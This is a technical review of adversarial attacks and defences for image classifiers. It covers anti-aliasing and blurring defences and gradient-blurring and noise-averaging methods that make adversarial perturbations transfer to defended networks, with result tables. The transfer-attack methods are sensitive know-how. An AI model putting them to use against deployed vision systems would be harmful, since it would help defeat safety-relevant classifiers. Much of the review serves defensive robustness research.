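Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, compared several versions of the same networks. One version blurs its input with the weights [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16, apparently during both training and testing. This is the same as applying the smaller blur twice, so it leaves a quarter of a four-pixel wave and 73% of an eight-pixel one. They attacked the networks using 20 steps of PGD, with full access to each network, including the blur.

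On CIFAR-10, the blur raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 11.7% to 29.7% at a budget of 2/255, and from 0.4% to 4.0% at 4/255. At the usual 8/255, the network misclassified essentially every image with or without the blur. The blur lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are 64 pixels wide, robust accuracy was about 4% with or without the blur, even at 2/255. A five-pixel blur covers a smaller part of a larger picture, which may be why it helped less there.

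### Training on smaller images

Shrinking an image permanently discards detail, so a network trained on small images cannot amplify that detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how input size affects vulnerability. They trained 64 networks on each of three datasets, one for each combination of four image widths, four network designs and four kinds of training: ordinary training, adversarial training, training on JPEG-compressed images, and training on images cleaned by a denoising network.

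Their white-box attack follows the gradient in small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. They score each network by how much the attack has to change the images to fool it on 90% of those it had classified correctly. They measure the change as mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value. The table gives this score for the most robust network at each width, in millionths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

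| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| Food | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| AI-generated images, labelled by generator | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

The attack needed 6 to 22 times less mean squared error (MSE) at 400 pixels than at 64. On the food photographs, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 levels out of 255 to 1.9. But the total L2 norm of these perturbations rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, because a 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values. Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the MSE of untargeted ones on average, and they also became easier at higher resolutions.

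Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle the cause. Theorists' arguments that adversarial examples are unavoidable in spaces with very many dimensions rely on proofs that assume each class spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Real image classes fill so little of that space that one well-known bound gives no guarantee.

One of the four network designs resizes every image to 224 pixels and passes it to the same frozen CLIP encoder. On the food photographs, with no defence, the MSE an attack needed still fell from 4.0 to 0.6 millionths as the original images grew. Smaller images gave the attacker fewer options, because a 64-pixel image enlarged to 224 pixels can hold hardly any waves shorter than seven pixels. This fits the idea that fine detail lets an attacker succeed with smaller perturbations, although the clean images and the small classifier on top of the encoder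 also differed between widths.

Training on filtered images usually helped much less than adversarial training. For ResNet-50 on the food photographs, denoising raised the MSE an attack needed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, compared with 23 to 42 for adversarial training. Adversarial training also produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and width. With the CLIP encoder, denoising helped more on the food photographs, raising the MSE by a factor of 15 to 18, compared with only about 2 for adversarial training, perhaps because the encoder was frozen and could not adapt.

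A defender who shrinks large photographs to exploit the resolution effect has to average over all their pixels. Plain bilinear shrinking from 400 pixels a side to 64 uses only about four of every 39 pixels, so an attacker who changes just those needs about a tenth of the MSE of changing every pixel. This would cancel most or all of the advantage. The networks with smaller inputs were also generally less accurate on clean images.

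### An anti-aliased pooling layer, step by step

Convolutional networks also shrink images internally. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position, and the network halves the maps' width every few layers. Most designs don't blur the maps first, so fine detail can alias.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added the missing blur. His example uses max pooling, which here takes the larger value in each pair of neighbours and moves on by two positions. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 it gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one pixel, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so a tiny shift changes the output completely. The anti-aliased layer works as follows:

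1. Take the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour at every position, without skipping any. Treating the row as a ring, this gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
2. Blur the result with [1/4, 1/2, 1/4], which gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.
3. Keep every second value. Depending on the starting point, this gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75.

Blurring reduces the largest difference between the two possible outputs from 1 to 0.25. On ImageNet, a five-weight blur raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Two shifted copies of a photograph got the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%. Zhang tested only one attacker, which shifts the image to the position that is worst for the classifier. He left adversarial perturbations to future work and used no adversarial training.

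Blurring before each shrinking step doesn't remove all aliasing. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) attributes the remaining aliasing to the network's nonlinear steps. The most common of these, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It turns the wave 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, whose average is 0.25. The same wave shifted by half a pixel is 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and its average after the ReLU is 0.35. No later blur can remove this difference. Half-pixel shifts are common inside a network, because a one-pixel shift of the image becomes a half-pixel shift once a layer has halved the width.

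### Anti-aliasing with fast adversarial training

A small blur also lets through some aliasing at the shrinking step itself, because it weakens a wave that repeats every three pixels without removing it. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by taking the feature map's Fourier transform, discarding the frequencies too high for a grid of half the width, and transforming the rest back at the smaller size.

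Without adversarial training, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 1/255 only from 7.2% to 10.0%, a gain that Grabinski and colleagues call marginal.

The layer made a much larger difference to a faster form of adversarial training, which uses one-step FGSM examples instead of the standard multi-step attack. Training on FGSM examples often ends in catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to FGSM but to almost no other attack. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 for one network design after FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

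| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, training stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 3.8% |
| Zhang's blur | 86.2% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| FrequencyLowCut | 84.8% | 58.3% | 36.7% |

The 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack is credible because the pooling layer is linear, so AutoAttack can take exact gradients through it, and AutoAttack also includes an attack that needs no gradients. But the robustness comes from the adversarial training, and the filter helps by keeping that training from collapsing. On CIFAR-100, where FGSM training did not collapse with ordinary pooling, the new layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 11.1% to 15.4%.

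The follow-up, *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023), supports this reading. It repeated the FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds, and this time the design from the table did not collapse with ordinary pooling. That design reached 32.5% under PGD, and FrequencyLowCut raised this by only 0.6 points. On a wider network, FrequencyLowCut averaged 29.7% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed despite the filter.

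The same paper introduces a pooling layer with a more gradual frequency cutoff, because a sharp one leaves ripples around edges. Without adversarial training, this layer raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 36.0% to 57.7% under FGSM at 1/255. Under a multi-step attack with the same perturbation limit, accuracy rose only from 0.07% to 0.67%.

### Anti-aliasing the whole network

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba change more than the pooling layers. They blur before every shrinking step and temporarily enlarge the feature maps around each ReLU so that the maps can hold the higher frequencies the ReLU creates. They also change the ReLU itself, shifting each channel upwards where necessary so that at least 60% of its values are above zero. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step PGD attack.

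| Training and network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, anti-aliasing throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Adversarial training, anti-aliasing in the first two of five blocks | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

Anti-aliasing alone helps a good deal against very small perturbations, far more than blurring the input. Part of that gain comes from the modified ReLU, since the blurs did much worse without it on this network. Little of the protection remains at 8/255. Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training slightly lowers accuracy at every budget in the table.

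The combination did better against attacks limited by the L2 norm, which the adversarial training had not used. At the largest L2 budget, anti-aliasing raised accuracy from 22.3% to 38.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.3% to 47.1% on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet result needs a stronger test, because accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 47.1% while the budget quadrupled, and such a slow decline can be a sign of gradient masking.

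### Smoothing the feature maps

A defender can also smooth feature maps without shrinking them. Blurring the image before the first convolution gives the same result as blurring the convolution's output, except at the edges, because both operations are linear and treat every position alike. Blurring after the whole first layer gives a different result only if a nonlinear step comes between the convolution and the blur, or if the layer has already shrunk the map, so that the same blur window covers more of the image.

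In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) found that, in practice, blurring after the first layer protected a traffic-sign classifier from a sticker attack much better than blurring the input. The stickers can change only small patches of a stop sign but can change them strongly. Stickers computed on the unfiltered network succeeded 90% of the time. A 5×5 blur on the input reduced that to 67.5%. The same blur after the first layer reduced it to 17.5%, but also lowered accuracy on clean stop signs from 100% to 87.5%.

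They then trained networks to produce smooth first-layer maps, without adversarial training. One version penalises differences between neighbouring values (total variation), and another penalises the difference between the map and its moving average. The table gives the attacker's highest success rate across the 17 target labels.

| Network | White-box attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | – |
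| 5×5 filter, learned | 47.5% | 75% |
| Moving-average penalty | 10% | 47.5% |
| Total variation penalty | 17.5% | 20% |

Raju and Lipasti conclude that total variation is the truly robust choice, but the evidence is thin. They tested only 40 photographs, so 20% is eight photographs. Their adaptive attack on this network also adds the defender's smoothness penalty to the attacker's own loss, which may keep the perturbations too small. They were about a fifth the size of the ordinary attack's, and the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one on three of the seven defended networks. When the attacker could instead change every pixel by up to 8/255, PGD succeeded on every image against every version they tested.

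The best-supported gain from smoothing features comes from Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. (Cihang Xie also led the work on random resizing.) They added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152. In the best version, each block replaces the feature vector xᵢ at position i with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

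The weight f is larger for positions with similar features, and C makes the weights add up to 1. The block then uses a learned 1×1 convolution to mix the channels of the smoothed map and adds the result to the original map, so the network can keep detail that smoothing would remove.

All the networks in the robustness tests were trained adversarially. Under a targeted white-box PGD attack with a budget of 16, the blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% after 10 steps and from 39.2% to 42.6% after 2,000. The attack took gradients through the blocks, so the gain of about three points holds even when the attacker knows the defence. The gain is small compared with the 39.2% that the adversarially trained network reaches without the blocks, and untargeted attacks would probably lower both figures.

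The smoothing itself seems responsible for the gain under white-box attack, where blocks with only the 1×1 convolution did worse than blocks with any of the filters, even a 3×3 mean or median. But against five transfer attacks, the small local filters scored 43.6% to 44.4%, about the same as the 44.1% without smoothing. Averaging over all positions reached 46.4%.

More recent designs are meant to be more selective than a blur. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes modules that rebalance low and high frequencies in the feature maps, and others that suppress channels that look unreliable for a given image. One later module separates the unreliable features and corrects them, because discarding them would lose information that helps identify the object.

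## Why does blurring the gradient make attacks work on other models?

The CAAD 2018 competition, a successor to the NIPS 2017 contest, limited attackers to a perturbation of 32/255 and about one second per image. Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks. For the targeted track, they ran MI-FGSM on a source ensemble, a group of networks that the attack tries to fool together, and had time for only ten steps. Blurring the gradient with a Gaussian filter at each step added almost no time. The table gives targeted success rates on 1,000 images.

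| Target | MI-FGSM | With random resizing | With gradient blurring | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (in the ensemble) | 99.7% | 73.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 (in the ensemble) | 87.4% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 72.7% |
| NASNet | 0.12% | 0.86% | 29.6% | 45.9% |
| Guided denoiser | 0% | 0.05% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.05% | 17.6% | 45.3% | 58.4% |

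NASNet is the fairest test of transfer here because it was not in the ensemble. The guided denoiser, which won the 2017 defence track, cleans the image with a trained network before classifying it. Both this defence and the random resizing defence use the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 as a classifier, so the attacker already had part of each target. But without the blur, the attack almost never fooled either defence, even though it fooled the classifier alone 87.4% of the time.

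Random resizing needs many more steps to help, and after ten steps its main effect was to weaken the attack on the source networks. Blurring left that attack nearly intact.

Sharma and colleagues chose the filter because they hoped smoother gradients would point towards patterns that people also find meaningful. They called the size of the effect surprising and "not well-understood". But the blurred attack succeeded at most 0.04% of the time against two harsher defences of their own, one of which keeps only the two highest bits of each pixel value.

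### From shifted images to one blurred gradient

Dong and colleagues arrived at the same operation from another direction in their translation-invariant attack of 2019. They wanted a perturbation that still works when the image moves by a few pixels. If T_ij shifts an image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, the attack maximises a weighted average of the loss over all shifts of up to k pixels:

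$$\sum_{i,j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x), y)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of each term is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same amount:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big( (\nabla J)(T_{ij}(x), y) \big)$$

Computing this exactly for k = 7 takes 225 backward passes per step. Dong and colleagues avoid that by assuming that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is about the same as the gradient at the original. Every term is then the same gradient moved by a different amount. A weighted sum of shifted copies is a convolution, so one backward pass is enough:

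$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)$$

Here W is the kernel of weights w_ij, and the asterisk stands for convolution. In MI-FGSM, the blurred gradient replaces the ordinary one before the momentum step.

Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it is in the image. They shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels in each direction and found that the average loss of four networks varied smoothly. However, this test doesn't measure the gradient, which is what the assumption is about.

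A network that truly ignored position would in fact break the assumption. If J(T(x), y) = J(x, y) for every image, then differentiating both sides gives

$$T^{-1}\big((\nabla J)(T(x), y)\big) = (\nabla J)(x, y)$$

The gradient moves with the image, so moving it back recovers the original gradient. All 225 terms are then identical, and their average isn't blurred.

The assumption does hold for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same for every image. In a real network, part of the gradient presumably follows the object and part is tied to the pixel grid. Averaging gradients over images that were actually shifted would blur only the part tied to the grid, whereas the kernel blurs both. The derivation is therefore a weak argument for the kernel, and the case for using it rests on how well it works.

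### Choosing the kernel

Dong and colleagues compared uniform, linear and Gaussian kernels. The uniform kernel gives every shift the same weight, while the linear kernel's weights fall linearly from the centre along each axis. They computed perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on eight defences. The table gives the untargeted success rate averaged over the eight defences.

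| Attack | No blur | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8% | 23.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 26.8% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 19.7% | 29.8% | 40.0% | 41.1% |

All three kernels work much better than no blur. Dong and colleagues attribute the uniform kernel's weaker results to its giving large shifts as much weight as small ones, even though the perturbation has to work on the unshifted image.

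The kernels' frequency responses suggest another reason. A uniform kernel 15 pixels wide reverses the sign of a wave that repeats every ten pixels and keeps 22% of its height, much as the three-pixel mean reverses the alternating perturbation. The attacker would then push that wave in the wrong direction. The linear kernel never reverses a wave, because it is the same as applying a uniform kernel of eight pixels twice, and the second pass undoes any reversal by the first.

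Dong and colleagues give a Gaussian kernel of radius k a standard deviation of σ = k/√3 and say that this makes the radius 3σ. This is an error, because the radius is then only about 1.73σ. A radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3. For a kernel 15 pixels wide, k is 7, and the two formulas give standard deviations of 4.0 and 2.3 pixels.

The difference matters when reproducing the attack because, along one axis, the wider version keeps 36% of a 16-pixel wave and the narrower one keeps 66%. The experiments probably used the narrower one, since common implementations cut the kernel off at three standard deviations.

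Dong and colleagues tested kernels from 1 pixel wide, which means no blur, to 21 pixels wide. Success against the defences rose with kernel size until it levelled off at about 15 by 15 pixels, and they used a width of 15 in later experiments.

A wide kernel also makes the perturbation easier to see. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes the blurred attack as widely used but notes that it often leaves noticeable textures, especially in smooth parts of a picture. The paper's version therefore adapts the kernel to the image, with almost uniform weights in rough areas and weights that fall off quickly from the centre in smooth areas. Because the kernel varies with position, the method no longer corresponds to averaging over shifts of the whole image.

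### Results against eight defences

The strongest attack that Dong and colleagues tested combines gradient blurring, momentum and random resizing. They ran it on four source networks together: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet-152. Unlike the 2018 entry, the attack used no adversarially trained source networks.

| Defence | Without blurring | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
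| Adversarially trained Inception v3, first version | 66.0% | 84.8% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3, second version | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 45.9% | 78.0% |
| Guided denoiser | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 51.7% | 81.4% |
| JPEG compression | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Total variation minimisation | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Third place in the 2017 competition | 63.7% | 83.1% |
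| Average | 61.9% | 82.0% |

(Total variation minimisation rebuilds the image while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.)

Blurring raised the attack's success rate by 20 points on average, but the gain ranged from 0.9 points against JPEG compression to 32 against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The unblurred attack already beat JPEG 82.5% of the time, and with blurring the success rate was between 78% and 85% against all eight defences. The gain was also smallest against JPEG with plain MI-FGSM, a weaker attack. Blurring raised its success rate from 67.7% to 77.2% against JPEG, compared with 32.8% to 69.6% against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. One possible reason is that compression leaves much of an unblurred perturbation in place, so blurring helps less.

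The eight defences are also less varied than they seem. Three are adversarially trained networks, and the guided denoiser and the random resizing defence use such networks to classify images. The average therefore mostly measures how well blurred perturbations transfer from ordinary networks to adversarially trained ones.

### Does the gain come from insensitivity to position?

Dong and colleagues explain the gain by differences in which image regions networks rely on. They used class activation mapping, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a label. Three ordinary networks had similar heat maps, but four defences had different ones. In their account, an ordinary perturbation depends too much on the regions that the source network relies on, and making it insensitive to small shifts reduces that dependence.

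This is hard to accept as the main explanation. A kernel 15 pixels wide moves the gradient by at most seven pixels along each axis, about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel image. That is very little if the defence relies on a different part of the object.

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) tested real shifts separately from resizing. It ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images, moving the image at random during the attack and using no blurring kernel. When the source network had ordinary training, the shifts raised the success rate on other networks by 8.5 percentage points. When the source was adversarially trained, the shifts lowered the success rate by 2.3 points, while blurring the gradient with a kernel lowered it by 18.4 points.

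The loss from adversarially trained sources is difficult to reconcile with the explanation based on regions. Jiang and Chen's ImageNet targets were ordinary networks, so source and target should have relied on different parts of the image, just as they should when the source is ordinary and the target is adversarially trained. Blurring should therefore have helped here too, by loosening the attack's tie to the source's regions.

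The large difference between real shifts and the kernel is also consistent with the problem in the derivation. If the two were nearly equivalent, as Dong and colleagues assume, they should have reduced the attack's success by similar amounts.

### Fine detail that belongs to the source network

The other explanation is that an ordinary network's gradient contains a lot of fine detail specific to that network. Blurring removes this detail, so the attacker uses the perturbation budget on coarser patterns that also affect other networks.

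Some of this detail comes simply from the way a network shrinks its feature maps. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example, a convolution layer that moves two pixels at a time and multiplies each block of four pixels by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient of the sum of the layer's outputs is this block repeated across the image, with −1 at every fourth pixel. The pattern appears even when the image is uniform.

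Suppose that a second network has the same layer, but its blocks start one pixel further along. An attacker who uses the sign of the first network's gradient raises that network's output by 4ε per block. On the second network, two pixels in each block raise the output and two lower it by the same amount, so the output does not change. If the attacker first blurs the gradient with [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] along both axes, the gradient becomes 0.5 everywhere, and the attack raises the output by 2ε per block on both networks. As with the four-pixel classifier, blurring halves the effect on the source but makes the attack work on a target that it previously did not affect.

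In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found such artefacts in full-sized networks, where fine noise in the gradient was spoiling their explanations of a classifier's decisions. As the gradient passed back through a ResNet-50, its share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer. Max pooling sends the whole gradient entry to the largest pixel and nothing to its neighbours, which breaks up any smooth pattern. Replacing max pooling with average pooling largely removed the jumps. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so much of the fine detail comes from the network's structure rather than from what it has learned about images.

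Muzellec and colleagues also checked how much information a low-pass filter removes from the gradient. They used the filtered gradient to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly. The predictions were almost as accurate as those from the full gradient, and far better than those from a gradient of zeros or one with its entries shuffled.

This shows that the coarse part describes the network well for general changes to the image. The fine part may still be useful to an attacker who targets that particular network, because an adversarial perturbation is chosen to line up with whatever the gradient contains. Transfer was not tested either, and two networks with the same arrangement of pooling layers may share some artefacts.

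Jiang and Chen computed the share of each network's gradient spectrum that lies above half the maximum frequency, counting magnitudes on a logarithmic scale. The share was 0.37 to 0.57 for eight ordinary networks and 0.17 to 0.35 for three adversarially trained ones. A blur therefore has less noise to remove from the gradient of an adversarially trained source and is more likely to remove useful information. This would explain why the kernel reduced transfer success by 18.4 points when the attacker used such a source.

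Resizing shows the same pattern as blurring, since interpolation blurs the image slightly. It raised the success rate by 4.4 points for attacks made on ordinary models and lowered it by 9.7 points for attacks made on adversarially trained ones. When Jiang and Chen switched to bicubic interpolation, which blurs less, that drop shrank by about half.

In the 2018 table of targeted success rates, blurring still helped even though four of the five source networks were adversarially trained. Those four were trained with an early form of the method that did little against direct attacks. Under plain MI-FGSM, the strongest of them still gave the attacker's chosen label 87.4% of the time. Their gradients may have been nearly as noisy as those of ordinary networks, though Sharma and colleagues did not measure this.

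Removing fine detail therefore explains more of the evidence than insensitivity to position does. But averaging over real shifts also smooths out any pattern tied to the pixel grid, so the 8.5-point gain from shifts could come from either. Experiments that restrict the perturbation to chosen frequencies test the role of fine detail more directly. If that role is central, the benefit of blurring should also depend on the target model. Wang and colleagues do note in their 2026 benchmark that gradient blurring performs well on defended models but may behave differently on ordinary ones.

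### Averaging over noisy copies

Attackers can also smooth the gradient by averaging it over noisy copies of the image. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replace the gradient at each step with

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(x + \xi_i, y), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise-averaging experiments typically use m = 20 noisy copies of the image, with a noise standard deviation of 15 pixel levels out of 255. Each step therefore takes 20 backward passes, compared with one for blurring.

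Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image removes changes from one image to the next, while blurring it removes changes from one pixel to the next. The four-pixel classifier is linear, so its gradient is (3, −1, 1, −3) at every image and averaging over noisy copies leaves it the same. Blurring turns it into (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

When small changes to the image redirect the gradient, averaging over noisy copies of the image spreads the gradient over neighbouring pixels, much as a blur would. Suppose a max-pooling layer compares two neighbouring pixels with values 100 and 103. Without noise, the gradient goes entirely to the second pixel. With noise of standard deviation 15 added to each pixel, the first is larger about 44% of the time, so the average gradient is split 0.44 to 0.56.

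Wu and colleagues argue that the source network's loss fluctuates sharply around each image and that these fluctuations do not carry over to other networks. They measured the cosine similarity between the source's gradient and the target's on 5,000 images for two pairs of networks. The similarity rose steadily as they averaged the source's gradient over more copies of each image.

They also moved an image along the part of a ResNet-34's gradient that averaging removes. A small step fooled the ResNet-34, but even a large one did not change a DenseNet-121's prediction. A small step along the averaged gradient fooled both models. This comparison covers only one image, but the transfer results are consistent with it. In the table, each attack had a budget of 15/255 and computed 100 gradients per image.

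| Source and target | I-FGSM | With noise averaging |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34 to DenseNet-121 | 51.5% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 to VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The two attacks used comparable computing time, but I-FGSM took 100 small steps and the averaged attack took five large ones, so some of the difference may come from I-FGSM overfitting to the source model. When both attacks took five steps and used momentum, noise averaging still raised the success rate from 65.6% to 86.5% for perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 and tested on a DenseNet-121.

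The best noise strength was about 15 for a ResNet-18 source model and 20 for a DenseNet-161. Too little noise leaves the fluctuations in place, and too much gives the gradient of images that no longer resemble the original.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient acts as a high-pass filter and that averaging over perturbed inputs acts as a low-pass filter. "Frequency" here means how quickly a function fluctuates as its input values change, which can be confused with spatial frequency in an image. For example, if the loss varies as cos(ωx) with the value x of one pixel, its derivative is −ω sin(ωx), which gives faster fluctuations more weight. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which weakens faster fluctuations more.

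A Gaussian blur multiplies a wave across the image by the same factor as in the theorem, but for the blur, ω is the wave's spatial frequency and σ is the blur's width in pixels. In the theorem, ω describes how quickly the loss changes as pixel values change, and σ is the strength of the noise.

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, put a limit on how fast the averaged gradient can change. If a change of size 1 in the image, measured by the L2 norm, changes the loss by at most L, then for any two images x and x′

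$$\| G(x) - G(x') \|_2 \;\le\; \frac{L}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \; \| x - x' \|_2$$

where G is the exact average over the noise. The theorem as printed has σ² in place of σ, but the last integral in the proof is too small by a factor of σ. Doubling the noise therefore halves the limit and does not quarter it. Yun and colleagues reason that a steadier gradient depends less on peculiarities of the source network.

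Yun and colleagues' experiments support this only in part. Attacks whose gradients stayed more similar from one step to the next tended to transfer better. But the attack with added Gaussian noise had the most consistent gradients and transferred slightly less well than an attack using a mixture of other image changes, including greyscale conversion, sharpening and blanked-out patches. They conclude that factors besides smoothness may matter.

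A gradient can be steady and still full of fine detail, as the linear classifier's is. Jiang and Chen measured both properties and found that a real network, ConvNeXt-B, comes close to this. Its gradient had the largest share of high frequencies of the twelve networks they compared, at 0.57. When they changed its input by about one pixel level, the new gradient had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the old one, against 0.64 for a ResNet-50 with a similar share of high frequencies. Noise averaging should therefore have less to remove from ConvNeXt-B's gradient than from the ResNet-50's, while a blur would still remove plenty of fine detail from both.

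## Is it the low frequencies or the smaller search space that helps the attacker?

Blurring a perturbation removes fine detail and also leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from. Either effect could explain why blurred attacks transfer to other networks. Having fewer patterns gives an attack less chance to overfit to the source network and may let it find a good perturbation in fewer steps, whether or not the remaining patterns are low-frequency.

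In 2019, Sharma and colleagues separated the effect of low frequencies from that of a smaller search space by giving attackers equally large sets of low-frequency, high-frequency and randomly chosen patterns. Only attacks limited to the low-frequency patterns did better than an unrestricted attack, and only when a defended classifier was involved.

A smaller search space also means that the attacker needs a larger perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that an attacker on a linear classifier who can use only a random m of the d dimensions typically needs a perturbation with √(d/m) times the L2 norm of the smallest successful unrestricted one. An attacker who keeps a random 18.3% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about 2.3 times as large.

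### Four bands of equal size

Sharma and colleagues restricted the perturbation δ with a mask m, a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the DCT coefficients:

$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(m \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

The attack follows the gradient of J(x + FreqMask(δ), y) with respect to δ, so every step takes the mask into account. Each mask keeps n² of the 299² coefficients, with n set to 256, 128, 64 or 32. The table shows what the masks keep when n = 128, with wavelengths measured along the axis on which the pattern changes faster.

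| Mask | Coefficients kept | Wavelengths |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Both indices up to 128 | Longer than 4.7 pixels |
| Middle | Larger index from about 191 to 230 | 2.6 to 3.1 pixels |
| High | Larger index above about 270 | Shorter than 2.2 pixels |
| Random | About 29 random rows and the matching columns | Mixed |

The "middle" band is in the middle by number of coefficients, and most coefficients belong to short waves, so at this setting the experiment compares one coarse band with two fine ones. The random mask is the best control for the size of the search space, although it also keeps about 18% of the coarse coefficients.

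The attack was MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images. Untargeted attacks took one or ten steps with a budget of 16/255, and targeted attacks took ten steps with a budget of 32/255. The undefended target was NASNet. The defended target was the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, either alone or behind the preprocessing step of one of the top four defences from the 2017 competition. Those steps were the guided denoiser; random resizing and padding; a mixture of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations; and a median filter.

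Sharma and colleagues used four sources for transfer attacks: Inception v3, an ensemble of three ordinary networks, an adversarially trained Inception v3, and an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks.

### Only the low band helped

The low band beat the middle, high and random bands throughout. Whether it also beat an unrestricted attack depended on the target.

| Attack | Low band compared with no restriction |
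|---|---|
| White-box, adversarially trained network | Better with one untargeted step or ten targeted steps, about equal with ten untargeted steps |
| White-box, NASNet | Worse |
| Grey-box, preprocessing defences | Much better in every test |
| Transfer to defended networks, untargeted | Much better |
| Transfer to defended networks, targeted | Neither attack works |
| Transfer from ordinary networks to NASNet, untargeted | No gain |

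In the white-box tests, restricting the attack to low frequencies helped only when the unrestricted attack had too few steps to succeed reliably. An unrestricted attack can also produce every low-frequency perturbation, so with enough steps the restriction can only make the attack less effective.

In the grey-box tests, the low-frequency attack fooled the adversarially trained network equally often with and without the guided denoiser as a preprocessing step, even when the attack was targeted.

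Sharma and colleagues repeated the tests with two ordinary filters on the perturbation, a 7×7 Gaussian blur and bilinear downsampling-upsampling to a width of as little as 32 pixels. The results followed the same pattern. (They say they strengthened the Gaussian blur by decreasing its standard deviation, which would weaken it. They may have meant the number of standard deviations that the window spans, since decreasing that number flattens the weights.)

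### Why the low band beats other bands but not the whole spectrum

A linear classifier can produce the same ranking. Suppose that its weights, written as DCT coefficients, have size 4 for the coarsest 18.3% and size 2 for the rest. The smallest perturbation that changes the classification is larger when restricted to a band, by a factor equal to the norm of all the weights divided by the norm of the weights in that band. Suppose also that adversarial training then shrinks the coarse weights to 2 and the fine ones to 0.5.

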